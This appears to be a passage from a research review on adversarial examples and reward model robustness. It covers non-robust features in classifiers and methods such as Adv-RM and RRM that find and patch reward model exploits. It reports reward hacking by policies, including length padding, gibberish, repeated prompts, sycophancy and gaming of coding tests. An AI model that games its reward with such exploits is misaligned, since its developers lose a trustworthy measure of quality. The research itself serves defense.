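A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 on dogs and −0.3 on cats. If an attacker can shift it by 0.1, it still indicates the right class on average. If the attacker can shift it by 0.5 without visibly changing the picture, the average for dogs becomes −0.2, and the feature indicates the wrong class.

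Ordinary training encourages a network to use any feature that predicts the label, whether or not an attacker could reverse it. If the data contain predictive but brittle patterns, the network is likely to learn them.

### Two altered datasets

To test whether such patterns exist in real images, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove them from CIFAR-10. They treated the values in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network as the robust features. For each training image, they picked an unrelated image at random, altered it until its values in that layer nearly matched the training image's, and gave it the training image's label. Any pattern the robust network doesn't use should then come from the unrelated image and carry no information about the label.

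They trained a new network on this robust dataset using ordinary training, without attacks. As a control, they built another dataset by the same method from an ordinarily trained network. Here $\epsilon$ limits the Euclidean size of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.25$ | Robust accuracy, $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
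| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data made a network trained in the ordinary way somewhat robust, so the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data. But the new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained network that supplied its features.

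In the other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the brittle patterns and made everything else misleading. They altered each image slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a chosen target class, then labeled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a cat might be labeled "dog". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When the target classes were random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. When the target was always the class listed after the image's original class, accuracy was 43.7%.

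The second figure is more informative. A network that learned from the visible content of those images would have labeled every cat as the next class and got almost every test photograph wrong. The network could only do well by learning from the tiny changes. Because the test photographs were unaltered, those changes must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and predict their classes. So the original network was responding to real signal that people can't see.

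Robust features may partly explain the result with random labels. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, showed that the small changes can also carry faint traces of these features, which could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. This can't explain the result with shifted labels, because the robust features there point to the wrong class.

### Some adversarial examples are only bugs

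Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no such signal. He trained ten more networks on the same task and searched for changes that would fool the target network while the other ten still gave the right answer. These examples fooled the target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD examples fooled a fresh network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the shifted-label experiment with his own examples, the new network classified 2.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly. It had learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels, as a person would.

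He also constructed a task whose data, he argued, have no brittle features. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale from −1 to 1. But a deep network trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, failed under changes of 0.01. The same network was still robust after a single pass through the data.

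Preference data are far noisier than this. The labelers for InstructGPT disagreed on about 27% of comparisons, and a reward model that fits those disagreements closely may develop the same kind of bugs. Developers often stop training early for other reasons. Bukharin and colleagues, for instance, trained their reward models for one pass over the data.

Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. Because any function counts as a feature, every dataset has non-robust features, and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. This is a fair criticism of the definition, but it doesn't invalidate the relabeling experiment, which tests what networks learn. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from features, only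 that fixing bugs would not be enough. They added that Nakkiran's examples strengthened the link between features and transfer, because the examples that didn't fool other networks also taught them nothing.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether the brittle patterns are useful in general. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 with four methods, three of which use no labels. For each method, they divided the accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on the original images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples transferred easily between network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method. Most reward models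 learn from the same kind of comparison with the same kind of loss, so this gives little reason to expect them to have different weaknesses. The result does suggest that a grader trained in a different way would make a better check on them.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how often adversarial examples exploit a bug in one network and how often they manipulate features that other networks share. For each successful attack on a network, the paper measured how much the change to the image altered the average output of four copies trained from different random starting points. A score of 1 means the output changed as much as it differs between real images of the two classes, and a score near 0 indicates a bug in the attacked network. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 1 level out of 255, 64.3% of the successful examples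 scored below 0.10. The share fell to 39.6% at 3 levels and 0.2% at 8 levels. Weak attacks therefore mostly exploited bugs, while strong attacks almost always manipulated shared features. A policy has no limit on how far it can move from a given response, so if reward models behave the same way, most of what it exploits should be features.

Bugs were also fragile. Crawford and colleagues built a set of examples by Nakkiran's method and applied small random crops, flips, rotations and color changes. About 86% went back to the correct label, whereas about 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label. They then tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors solutions where small changes to the network's weights do little harm. It removed many of the bugs and raised robust accuracy against the weakest attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the features were as easy to manipulate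 as before, and at 5 levels robust accuracy was 0.7% with or without the method. A defense can therefore remove real bugs and do well against a weak attack without fixing the larger problem of manipulable features.

Crawford and colleagues later confirmed the relabeling results, with accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, but found that training on the robust dataset gave little protection against changes of up to 8 levels per pixel. Under that attack, a network trained on the dataset had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks used features, so the network was apparently relying on brittle ones again.

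One reason may be that robust and non-robust features are hard to separate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, trained a network on images whose only useful features were supposed to be non-robust, then tested it on images rebuilt to contain only robust ones. It scored 21% to 23%, about twice the rate of guessing. They concluded that many brittle features are small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than separate quirks of the dataset. Many suspect features of text are probably like this too. A thorough answer is usually longer than a careless one, so a reward model that ignores length loses some real information.

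### Changes that should leave quality alone

The definitions carry over to reward models with two substitutions. A comparison between a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ takes the place of the label, so a feature is useful if it tends to be higher for the chosen response. A set $T$ of edits that should not alter quality takes the place of small changes to pixels. A feature is then robustly useful if

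$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{t,\,t' \in T}\ f\big(x, t(y_c)\big) - f\big(x, t'(y_r)\big)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

for some $\gamma > 0$. Suppose chosen responses are 40 words longer than rejected ones on average, and $T$ includes adding up to 100 words of padding. Length is useful, because it predicts the choice in ordinary data. It is not robust, because padding the rejected response reverses the difference.

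Choosing $T$ is difficult because a paraphrase can lose a qualification and extra words can add information. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) handles this by making the same kind of edit to both responses and checking whether the reward model still ranks them in the same order. If quotation marks around a response make it slightly worse, they make both responses slightly worse. This test is cautious but weaker than the definition above, which lets the attacker pad one response and leave the other alone.

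A developer can also keep the response and swap the prompt. A response to a question about tax law is a bad answer to a request for a recipe, so its score should fall sharply. If a property of the response adds just as much to the score under the wrong prompt, it can't reflect how well the response answers the question. The developer can check for such properties by scoring two responses under a prompt that neither addresses. If one still scores much higher, the difference comes from something other than the prompt.

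### Length, format and wording

Length is the best-known brittle feature of reward models. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the longer response wins 80% of the comparisons in a dataset, a model can be right 80% of the time by counting tokens. It also proves that if such an artifact correlates perfectly with quality, it is impossible to tell from the data which of the two determines the labels. Human raters tend to favor longer responses, so a response labeled "better" may have won because of its length, whereas a picture labeled "cat" does show a cat. A reward model that has learned this bias will look more accurate on held-out comparisons than one that hasn't.

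Length bias and other exploits may also have some causes in common. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that trains one model to exploit the reward and another to detect the exploits. Training against sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also cut average response length from 347 tokens to 178, and training against length bias lowered the rate of sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. The effect on gaming in coding tasks was smaller. If the exploits rely on a common feature, such as a general preference for responses that seem eager to please, treating them one at a time could miss it.

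Wu and colleagues tested a wider range of edits. They applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons on which leading reward models exceed 95% accuracy. Some transformations are mechanical, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases and text converted to speech and back. The rest target code, mathematics or safety. They tested seven of the top reward models that output a score, and three language models that read both responses and pick one. Models of all types and sizes became less accurate, in many cases falling below the 50% expected from guessing. The scoring model that was best on the original comparisons was no longer best after 18 of the 28 transformations.

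The mathematics problems provide the clearest case of a non-robust feature. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every incorrect one puts it under an "# Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. In the worst case, then, the ranking depended on the format for at least 22% of the problems. The box predicts correctness perfectly on the benchmark, but any policy can learn to put a wrong answer in one. Most rankings stayed correct after the swap, so the reward model was also using something more reliable than the format.

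Other results are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues trained their own reward model in the ordinary way, and its accuracy on chat comparisons fell from 93.6% to 78.3% across the transformations, but by only 5.0 points under paraphrase. Some of the remaining loss came from odd inputs that a policy cannot cause, such as a prompt in a simple letter-substitution cipher, so those errors show that the model is brittle but not that a policy could exploit it. On the other hand, the researchers designed every edit by hand and did not target any particular model, and they expect edits tailored to one reward model to do more damage. They also found that some edits changed the scores drastically while leaving the rankings mostly intact, which matters because policy training uses the scores themselves. Training on paraphrases also reduced the accuracy lost to other edits.

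### Removing signals that ignore the prompt

Developers can correct for length if they know to look for it. ODIN, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues discuss, trains one output to track length and another to measure quality independently of length. But developers can't list every artifact in advance. Artifacts can also include bold type, bullet points, emojis and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:". RRM (robust reward model) is designed to remove all artifacts that don't depend on the prompt, without requiring developers to identify them.

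The method takes each prompt with its chosen and rejected responses and adds the chosen and rejected responses from two other prompts picked at random. The six responses form 15 pairs. One pair is the original comparison. In eight pairs, only one response addresses the prompt, and it is labeled the winner. In the other six, neither response addresses the prompt, so the pair is labeled a tie.

Even if the longer response wins 80% of the original comparisons, length barely predicts the labels of the 14 new ones, because the off-topic responses come from the same pool as the rest. A model that always picked the longer response would be right on about 52% of the full set, counting each tie as half. The same holds for bold type, emojis or any other pattern that does not depend on the prompt. Adding these comparisons is similar to building the robust dataset, where every image began as an unrelated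 picture so that unwanted patterns would no longer predict the label. Both methods change the data and then train in the ordinary way.

Training on this data raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B from 80.61% to 84.15% on RewardBench, so removing artifacts doesn't always reduce clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with each reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares responses and corrects for length, the policy trained with RRM had a win rate of 52.49%, compared with 33.46% for the policy trained without it. Both policies learned through direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to a set of compared responses instead of letting it search for high scores throughout training, so it puts less pressure on a reward model than the training described in the previous section. Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead and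 also found RRM a strong baseline, although policies trained on it were less stable than those trained with their own method.

This protection has two gaps. The original comparisons are still in the data, and in those the longer response still wins 80% of the time. A network could learn to check whether both responses address the prompt and, if they do, prefer the longer one. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that their data eliminate the artifact's influence, but it relies only on the added comparisons, so it doesn't rule this out. The possibility is worth taking seriously because networks trained on the robust dataset still came to rely on brittle features. RRM also can't remove an artifact that depends on the prompt, such as agreeing with an opinion the user has just expressed, since the same sentence wouldn't be rewarded under another prompt.

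The off-topic comparisons may also be too easy for the reward model to learn much from them. When Bukharin and colleagues used responses to other prompts as an attack, the attack did not fool an ordinary reward model on any of 128 prompts. If that is typical, much of the benefit may come from the ties, because they penalize the model for preferring one irrelevant response to another on style alone.

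### Do exploits transfer between reward models?

Nakkiran's experiment suggests a way to tell whether an exploit comes from a feature or a bug. Reward models that learn from similar data should learn similar features, so an exploit that uses one of those features should also fool models that weren't used to find it, while an exploit that relies on a bug should fool only the model it came from. Ilyas and colleagues found the expected pattern in classifiers. They trained five network designs on the relabeled images made with one network, and that network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the images.

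For reward models, the test would begin with exploits found against one model. People would first confirm that the responses are bad, since a good response should score well on every model. Researchers would then score the exploits with copies of the model trained from other random starting points, models trained on different preference data, and models built on different language models. Because reward models use different scales, researchers would compare each score with the same model's scores for ordinary responses. An exploit that scores high on none of the copies is a bug. One that scores high on the copies but not on the models trained on different preference data probably comes from the data.

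Retraining the reward model or averaging the scores of several copies should weaken a bug, but neither will help much against a feature that every copy has learned. To address such a feature, a developer needs different data, different labels or a different training objective.

Some evidence suggests that different reward models rely on the same features. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model learned to write preambles that led other language models to produce responses one judge model scored highly. Three judges that had no role in the training also gave these responses their highest scores. But the judges were language models, not reward models trained on comparisons, and their agreement could also mean that the responses had improved. *HARVE* (2026) introduces 1,203 pairs of good and exploitative responses covering 13 kinds of exploit, and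 reports severe failures on particular kinds of exploit across eight reward models. The hand-made edits in reWordBench also worsened the performance of every type of reward model that Wu and colleagues tested.

Other evidence points to bugs. Bukharin and colleagues found a different weakness in each of three large reward models. Attacks on one model transferred weakly, and attacks did not transfer between the other two. *Reward Under Attack* tested transfer between problems within the same reward model. The researchers searched for token sequences that raised the scores of solutions to eight competition problems, then added them to solutions to eight new problems. For one model, based on Qwen 7B, the sequences did not raise scores on the new problems, even though small changes to the sequences had barely lowered scores on the original ones. A policy would gain very little reward from an exploit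 this specific.

Most of this disagreement may come from how researchers look for exploits. Bukharin and colleagues searched for responses that the target model scored highly and a second reward model scored poorly, much as Nakkiran searched for changes that would leave his other networks unaffected. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the largest Nemotron model, the second model was the other Nemotron model, so the search favored exploits that didn't transfer between the two. Hand-made tests are biased toward exploits that do transfer, because people test for flaws they have already seen in many models, such as rewarding length, flattery and formatting.

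On balance, the evidence suggests that the exploits people can name come from shared features, but it doesn't show how many of the others are bugs. The evidence is thin because none of these experiments took exploits from ordinary policy training, confirmed with human raters that the responses were bad, and then scored them with independently trained reward models. Policy training should favor features because it reinforces whatever works across many prompts and wordings, but this is inferred from how training works and from the results on classifiers.

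Until someone runs that experiment, developers should be careful with tests that use a second reward model as the gold reward. Such a test detects an exploit only when the two models disagree. If both overrate length, a policy that pads its answers will appear to be improving.

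## Generating adversarial responses for training

If a developer already knows what a reward model overrates, the obvious fix is to add examples to the training data and label them as worse. Exploits that nobody has noticed have to be found first. For image classifiers, PGD does this by searching for the worst perturbation of each training image, but text has no equally good search method. Even when a search turns up a suspicious response, the developer still has to decide whether it is bad.

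### Why the search is harder for text

PGD relies on small changes to pixel values, but a response is made of discrete tokens. The gradient shows which way to move a token's embedding, but a small move in that direction rarely lands on another token. An attacker can swap whole tokens instead, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 200-token response has about 20 million possible single-token swaps, and an exploit may need many swaps at once.

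There is also no agreed set of allowed perturbations for text. No measure of distance between texts guarantees that a small change preserves quality, so a changed response may deserve a different score. Inserting "not" can ruin a correct answer, while a complete rewrite can be just as good. Because reward models learn from comparisons, the search has to produce a pair of responses and a reliable judgment about which is better.

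### How Adv-RM builds its training pairs

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses reinforcement learning to train a language model, the attacker, to write bad responses that the reward model overrates. The attacker writes new responses instead of perturbing existing ones, so Adv-RM needs no perturbation set. It also needs no gradients from the reward model.

The attacker's reward combines two reward models. Call the target's score $r_1$ and the second model's score $r_2$, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold $T(x)$ is the target's average score for the reference policy's responses to prompt $x$. The attacker earns

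$$r_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant $C$ is large enough that any response below the threshold gets a lower reward than any response above it. Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12 for the weight $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda = 10$ and the threshold is 0. A response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 1.5 on both gets −13.5. Lowering the second model's score by one standard deviation increases the reward as much as raising the target's score by ten. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that the second model rates very low and the target rates at least slightly above average. Rewarding disagreement alone would not have been enough, because two models can disagree about how good an excellent response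 is.

The rest of the procedure turns the attacker's responses into training data:

1. Collect the responses that the attacker wrote during its training.
2. Keep a response only if the target scores it above $T(x)$ and its value of $r_1 - \lambda r_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the reference policy's responses. If those values are normally distributed, about one ordinary response in 40 would pass this second test.
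3. Pair each one with a response from the reference policy that the target scores above average for the same prompt. Label the ordinary response as chosen and the attacker's as rejected.
4. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch with the usual loss.
5. Attack the new reward model and repeat. Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds, when their attack no longer worked.

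No human reads the pairs, so the labels depend on the assumption that a large disagreement between the two models means a bad response. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption against a gold reward. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among the reference policy's responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's responses. This suggests that extreme disagreement is a fairly good sign of a bad response, but ordinary disagreement is mostly noise. It is also a reason to doubt the common alternative of penalizing the policy during training whenever several reward models disagree.

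### How often the attack succeeds

The main test used a synthetic setting in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold reward and labeled a set of comparisons. Two smaller reward models learned from those labels and differed only in the random seed that set the order of the training data. Adv-RM attacked one and used the other as the second model.

Under the standard criterion, an attack succeeds if it produces a pair of responses that the target ranks one way and the gold reward ranks the other way. Two similar responses can meet this by chance. The strict criterion requires the target to score the attacker's response above the average for ordinary responses while the gold reward puts it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. On 128 test prompts, the success rates were:

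| Attack | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, overoptimized | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| TextFooler (swaps words for synonyms) | 18.8% | 0% |
| StyleAdv (rewrites in another style) | 0% | 0% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |

The overoptimized policy had trained for 150 steps, three times as many as it took to reach its best quality. Many of its responses were still good, with only minor quirks such as excessive formatting, which partly explains its low success rate. TextFooler and StyleAdv come from research on text classifiers and make limited changes, as a norm-bounded attacker would. They made 50 attacks per prompt but did worse than Adv-RM, which wrote four responses to each prompt and submitted the one with the largest disagreement.

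On the training prompts, the full method had a strict success rate of 92.9%. The rate fell to 73.3% without the filter, to 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models, and to zero without the threshold. The last result makes sense because an attacker with no threshold can earn a high reward by writing something that both models reject.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four annotators judged 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced which response. Two language models judged 128 pairs in both orders, and a verdict counted only if it was the same both times. The table shows the share of attacks that each judge confirmed, with the human verdicts on an ordinary overoptimized policy for comparison.

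| Reward model | Overrated responses | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Overoptimized policy (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma 27B | Repeat the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Have gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | Lack punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

These weaknesses are surprisingly crude for models that rank so high on a benchmark. As a judge, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, while humans confirmed 83%, so it may have overlooked the same gibberish. DeepSeek-R1 erred in the other direction, confirming 56% of TextFooler's attacks on the Skywork model when humans confirmed 20%. A developer who replaced the annotators with one of these models could get a very different idea of how vulnerable a reward model is.

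Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly, and attacks on either Nemotron model did not transfer to the other. The choice of second model in the search helps explain this for the attacks on the 340B model, but not for those on the 70B model, because the 70B search used a different, in-house reward model. A developer therefore can't rely on a published collection of adversarial responses and has to run the search again for each reward model.

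### What the retrained reward models gained

The extra training is meant to let a policy learn from the reward model for longer without exploiting it. In the synthetic setting, policies trained against the Adv-RM reward model reached a slightly higher peak in gold reward than policies trained in the ordinary way. The difference was larger after the peak, when they showed very little overoptimization. When Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models on real preference data, policies trained against the hardened one stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps.

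Three automated judges measured quality in the real-data experiment, and one was Llama-Nemotron 70B, the reward model that overrated gibberish. An exploit that worked on all three judges would have looked like an improvement in quality. Still, the judges were larger than the reward model being tested, and the synthetic experiment had a result in the same direction.

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' image classifier by about eight percentage points, but with Adv-RM, the reward model's overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%. Accuracy improved on hard chat comparisons and reasoning and fell by about a point on ordinary chat. One possible reason for the difference is that Adv-RM adds only 1,000 pairs to an ordinary dataset, whereas Mądry and colleagues replaced every training image with an attacked one.

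The main drawback of Adv-RM is the computing time it needs. Training a reward model took 32 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 chips, and training a policy took 192, for a total of 224. Each round of Adv-RM trains an attacker, which takes as many GPU hours as training a policy, and then another reward model. Two rounds bring the total to 672 GPU hours.

Whether the 448 extra hours are worthwhile depends on how well a developer can tell when a policy has peaked. Peak quality barely improves, so a developer who could reliably spot the peak could stop there and do almost as well without the extra hours. But spotting the peak requires a trustworthy measure of quality, and developers use reward models because such measures are expensive. A reward model that tolerates three times as much training leaves more room for error in choosing when to stop.

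### When the second reward model is wrong

Adv-RM treats the second reward model as a stand-in for the truth. To see what this assumption does, write $q$ for a response's true quality, $s$ for the error that both models share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the errors specific to each. Then $r_1 = q + s + e_1$ and $r_2 = q + s + e_2$, and above the threshold the attacker earns

$$r_1 - \lambda r_2 = e_1 - \lambda e_2 - (\lambda - 1)(q + s)$$

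With $\lambda = 10$, each point by which both models overrate a response lowers the attacker's reward by nine points. Suppose a flattering response has a true quality of −2 and both models overrate it by 3, so each scores it 1. The attacker's reward is −9, less than it would get for a dull response that scores slightly above 0 on both. The reward therefore steers the attacker away from exploits that work on both models. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a response that every reward model overrates.

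In the synthetic setting, the two reward models had learned from the same labels, so they probably shared most of the biases in those labels. The search was therefore suited to finding bugs in one network, such as an odd reaction to missing punctuation, but poorly suited to finding features such as a preference for length. However, policies trained against the hardened reward model also showed little tendency to write longer responses, which doesn't quite fit this account. If the attacker's responses were often long, labeling them as worse would have reduced the length bias as a side effect.

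*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* tests how much the shared errors matter. Its attacker has no second reward model. It tries to score highly while avoiding detection by a classifier, called the auditor, that reads the target's internal values. The researchers retrained a reward model on this attacker's responses and compared it with one retrained by Adv-RM. For policies based on Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

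| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming of coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 53.8% | 43.7% |
| Retrained by Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the new attacker's responses | 43.1% | 32.3% |

The researchers attribute Adv-RM's weakness here to biases that both of its reward models learned from the same data. That probably explains some of the difference between the last two rows, which is only four or five points. With both retrained models, there was still far more gaming than before reinforcement learning, so a better search solved only a small part of the problem. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, who may have tuned Adv-RM less carefully than their own.

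The formula also shows how a good response can get a bad label. If the second model underrates a response, $e_2$ is negative and the attacker's reward rises by ten times the size of the error. Consider two responses that both score 1 on the target and −2 on the second model. One has a true quality of −2, and the target overrates it by 3. The other is a correct but unusual answer with a true quality of 1, which the second model underrates by 3. Because their scores are identical, both give the attacker a reward of 21 and pass the same filter, and Adv-RM labels both as bad.

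Mistakes of this kind were rare in the synthetic setting, where the gold reward confirmed 99.3% of the attacks on training prompts under the standard criterion. Most strange text is bad, so a search for strange text mostly finds bad responses. Mistakes may be more common with real reward models. Annotators did not confirm 21% of the attacks on Nemotron 340B, though they could also rate two responses as similar in quality. Human labelers disagree at least that often in ordinary preference data, but errors made by a search are less random. If the second model consistently scores terse answers or an uncommon dialect too low, every round of training could give the new reward model the same bias.

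Annotators could check the generated pairs and discard many of the mislabeled ones with a modest amount of work, since each round adds only about 1,000 pairs, a small fraction of what the InstructGPT labelers ranked. Checking would not add the shared exploits that the search avoided.

### Other ways to label generated responses

Some methods avoid a second reward model by producing responses whose quality is known in advance. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) starts with one policy trained to write good responses and another trained on reversed preferences to write bad ones. At each token, its method, REFORM, takes the policy's most likely continuations and favors those that make good responses score too low or bad responses score too high. REFORM keeps a good response only if it scores below the rejected response in the original pair, and a bad one only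 if it scores above the chosen response.

Searching in both directions partly solves the problem of unusual responses. In Adv-RM's pairs, the unusual response is always the rejected one, so a reward model could learn that unusual responses are bad. REFORM also supplies unusual responses labeled as good. But those labels can be wrong, because the reward model is right most of the time and steering a good policy toward low scores will sometimes make its responses worse. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check whether the responses still belonged to their intended class, but trained on them without new human labels, which they suggest adding as an improvement.

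REFORM finds its examples without reinforcement learning, and these added only about 10% to the training data. On average, the retrained reward models were less sensitive to padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, though they did slightly worse with capitalized ones. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs, too few to establish a real loss.

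*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) gets its labels from the edits. A language model rewrites a response so that it differs mainly in one attribute that should affect quality, and the direction of the change determines which version is labeled better. The method also adds off-topic pairs labeled as ties, much as RRM does. This lets the developer control what the reward model learns from the pairs, but only for attributes that a person or model has listed.

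Correctness can be checked more objectively in mathematics. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, trained a generator to put errors into correct solution steps while a process reward model learned to detect them. The generator received a reward of 1 for an incorrect step that the reward model accepted, 0 for one that it detected, and −1 for a step that was still correct. A program checked whether each step was correct by comparing it with a reference solution, using algebraic, numerical and other rule-based tests.

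The same program also restores something like a perturbation set. A new step must be between half and twice as long as the original and stay close to it in edit distance and meaning. These limits make automatic labels practical but confine the search to small errors near known solutions. A valid step that takes a different route from the reference could also fail the comparison.

Juneja and colleagues used the resulting reward model to train Gemma 3 12B, which then solved 86.8% of MATH500 problems, compared with 83.0% when trained with the strongest competing process reward model and 80.0% when rewarded only for correct final answers. The reward model still failed to flag solutions that applied a theorem without meeting its conditions, such as using a test for alternating series on a series whose terms do not strictly alternate. The researchers suspect that their generator seldom produced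 such errors. Using a larger generator helped more than using a larger reward model, which also suggests that attack quality was the limiting factor.

Gibberish is even easier to label, because a developer could safely mark all of it as bad. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, the attacker writes fluent text, and a fixed mapping replaces its tokens with others before the reward model scores the result. With two different mappings, 97.6% and 100% of the resulting texts outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. But training on these texts would mainly protect against exploits that an ordinary policy is unlikely to reach, because the search starts among nonsense that such a policy would almost never sample.

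For exploits in fluent text, the auditing experiments offer another way to reduce label errors. The researchers warn that treating every high-scoring response from an attacker as bad would add noise. Their filter looks at the target's internal values for the response and gives it a suspicion score

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

Here $G$ measures how far the response outscores the preferred response in the original data. $C$ is a cosine similarity, which is close to 1 if the response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. The filter selects responses that score highly in an unusual way. When the auditor trained on filtered examples and then helped score responses during policy training, the rate of gaming on coding tests was 18.4%, compared with 27.9% without the filter. The filter could still flag a good answer as an exploit if the answer is good in a way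 that the original pair doesn't illustrate.

### Correct labels may not be enough

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) started from exploits that a policy had developed during ordinary training. The researchers listed the exploited behaviors and had at least eight responses to each prompt. They paired a response that showed none of these behaviors with one that showed at least one, then retrained the reward model on the pairs. Its accuracy on test comparisons was about the same as before. When they trained a policy against it, response quality again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing.

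This test is more realistic than a search for disagreement because the examples came from the kind of policy that the reward model has to withstand. Its result is less encouraging than Adv-RM's, but other experiments showed an improvement. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), for instance, a judge model preferred policies trained against reward models that had learned from several kinds of attack. The results are compatible if retraining delays exploitation without preventing it.

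The choice of good responses may be part of the problem. In the experiment with listed exploits, the chosen response had to score in the top quarter on the original reward model. Adv-RM similarly requires the chosen response to score above average on the target. This avoids using a poor response as a good example, but it relies on the faulty reward model to identify good responses. If that model overrates confident language and nobody has listed this as an exploit, the chosen responses will tend to sound confident, and the retrained model may reward confidence even more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns of a similar effect when an evaluator and a policy adapt to each other, and recommends anchoring the process in preferences from outside the loop. For generated pairs, that would mean having people choose the good response as well as confirm the bad one.

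## Covering more than one kind of attack

A reward model trained to reject one kind of adversarial response may still overrate another. Developers can train it against several kinds at once, but image classifiers trained this way usually resist each attack less well than classifiers trained against that attack alone.

### Kinds of robustness that compete

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) compares two limits on how an attacker can change an image. One caps the change to each pixel, as in most of the classifier work described so far. The other caps the total change across the image, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against the per-pixel attack had 71.0% accuracy under that attack, but 16.4% when the attacker could use whichever of the two attacks worked on each image.

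Training on the more damaging attack for each image raised that figure to 61.1%. A network trained only against the total-change attack scored 66.2% under that attack, so a single network that matched the networks trained for each attack could have scored up to 66.2%. Joint training was also less effective against combined attacks. A network trained against per-pixel changes and small rotations got 65.7% of images right when the attacker had to choose one or the other, but 56.0% when the attacker could blend a smaller amount of each.

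Tramèr and Boneh proved that some of this competition is unavoidable in a simple task. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and one strong feature $x_0$ usually equals it. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Suppose $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. A single weak feature is almost useless, but their sum has mean $300y$ and standard deviation 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

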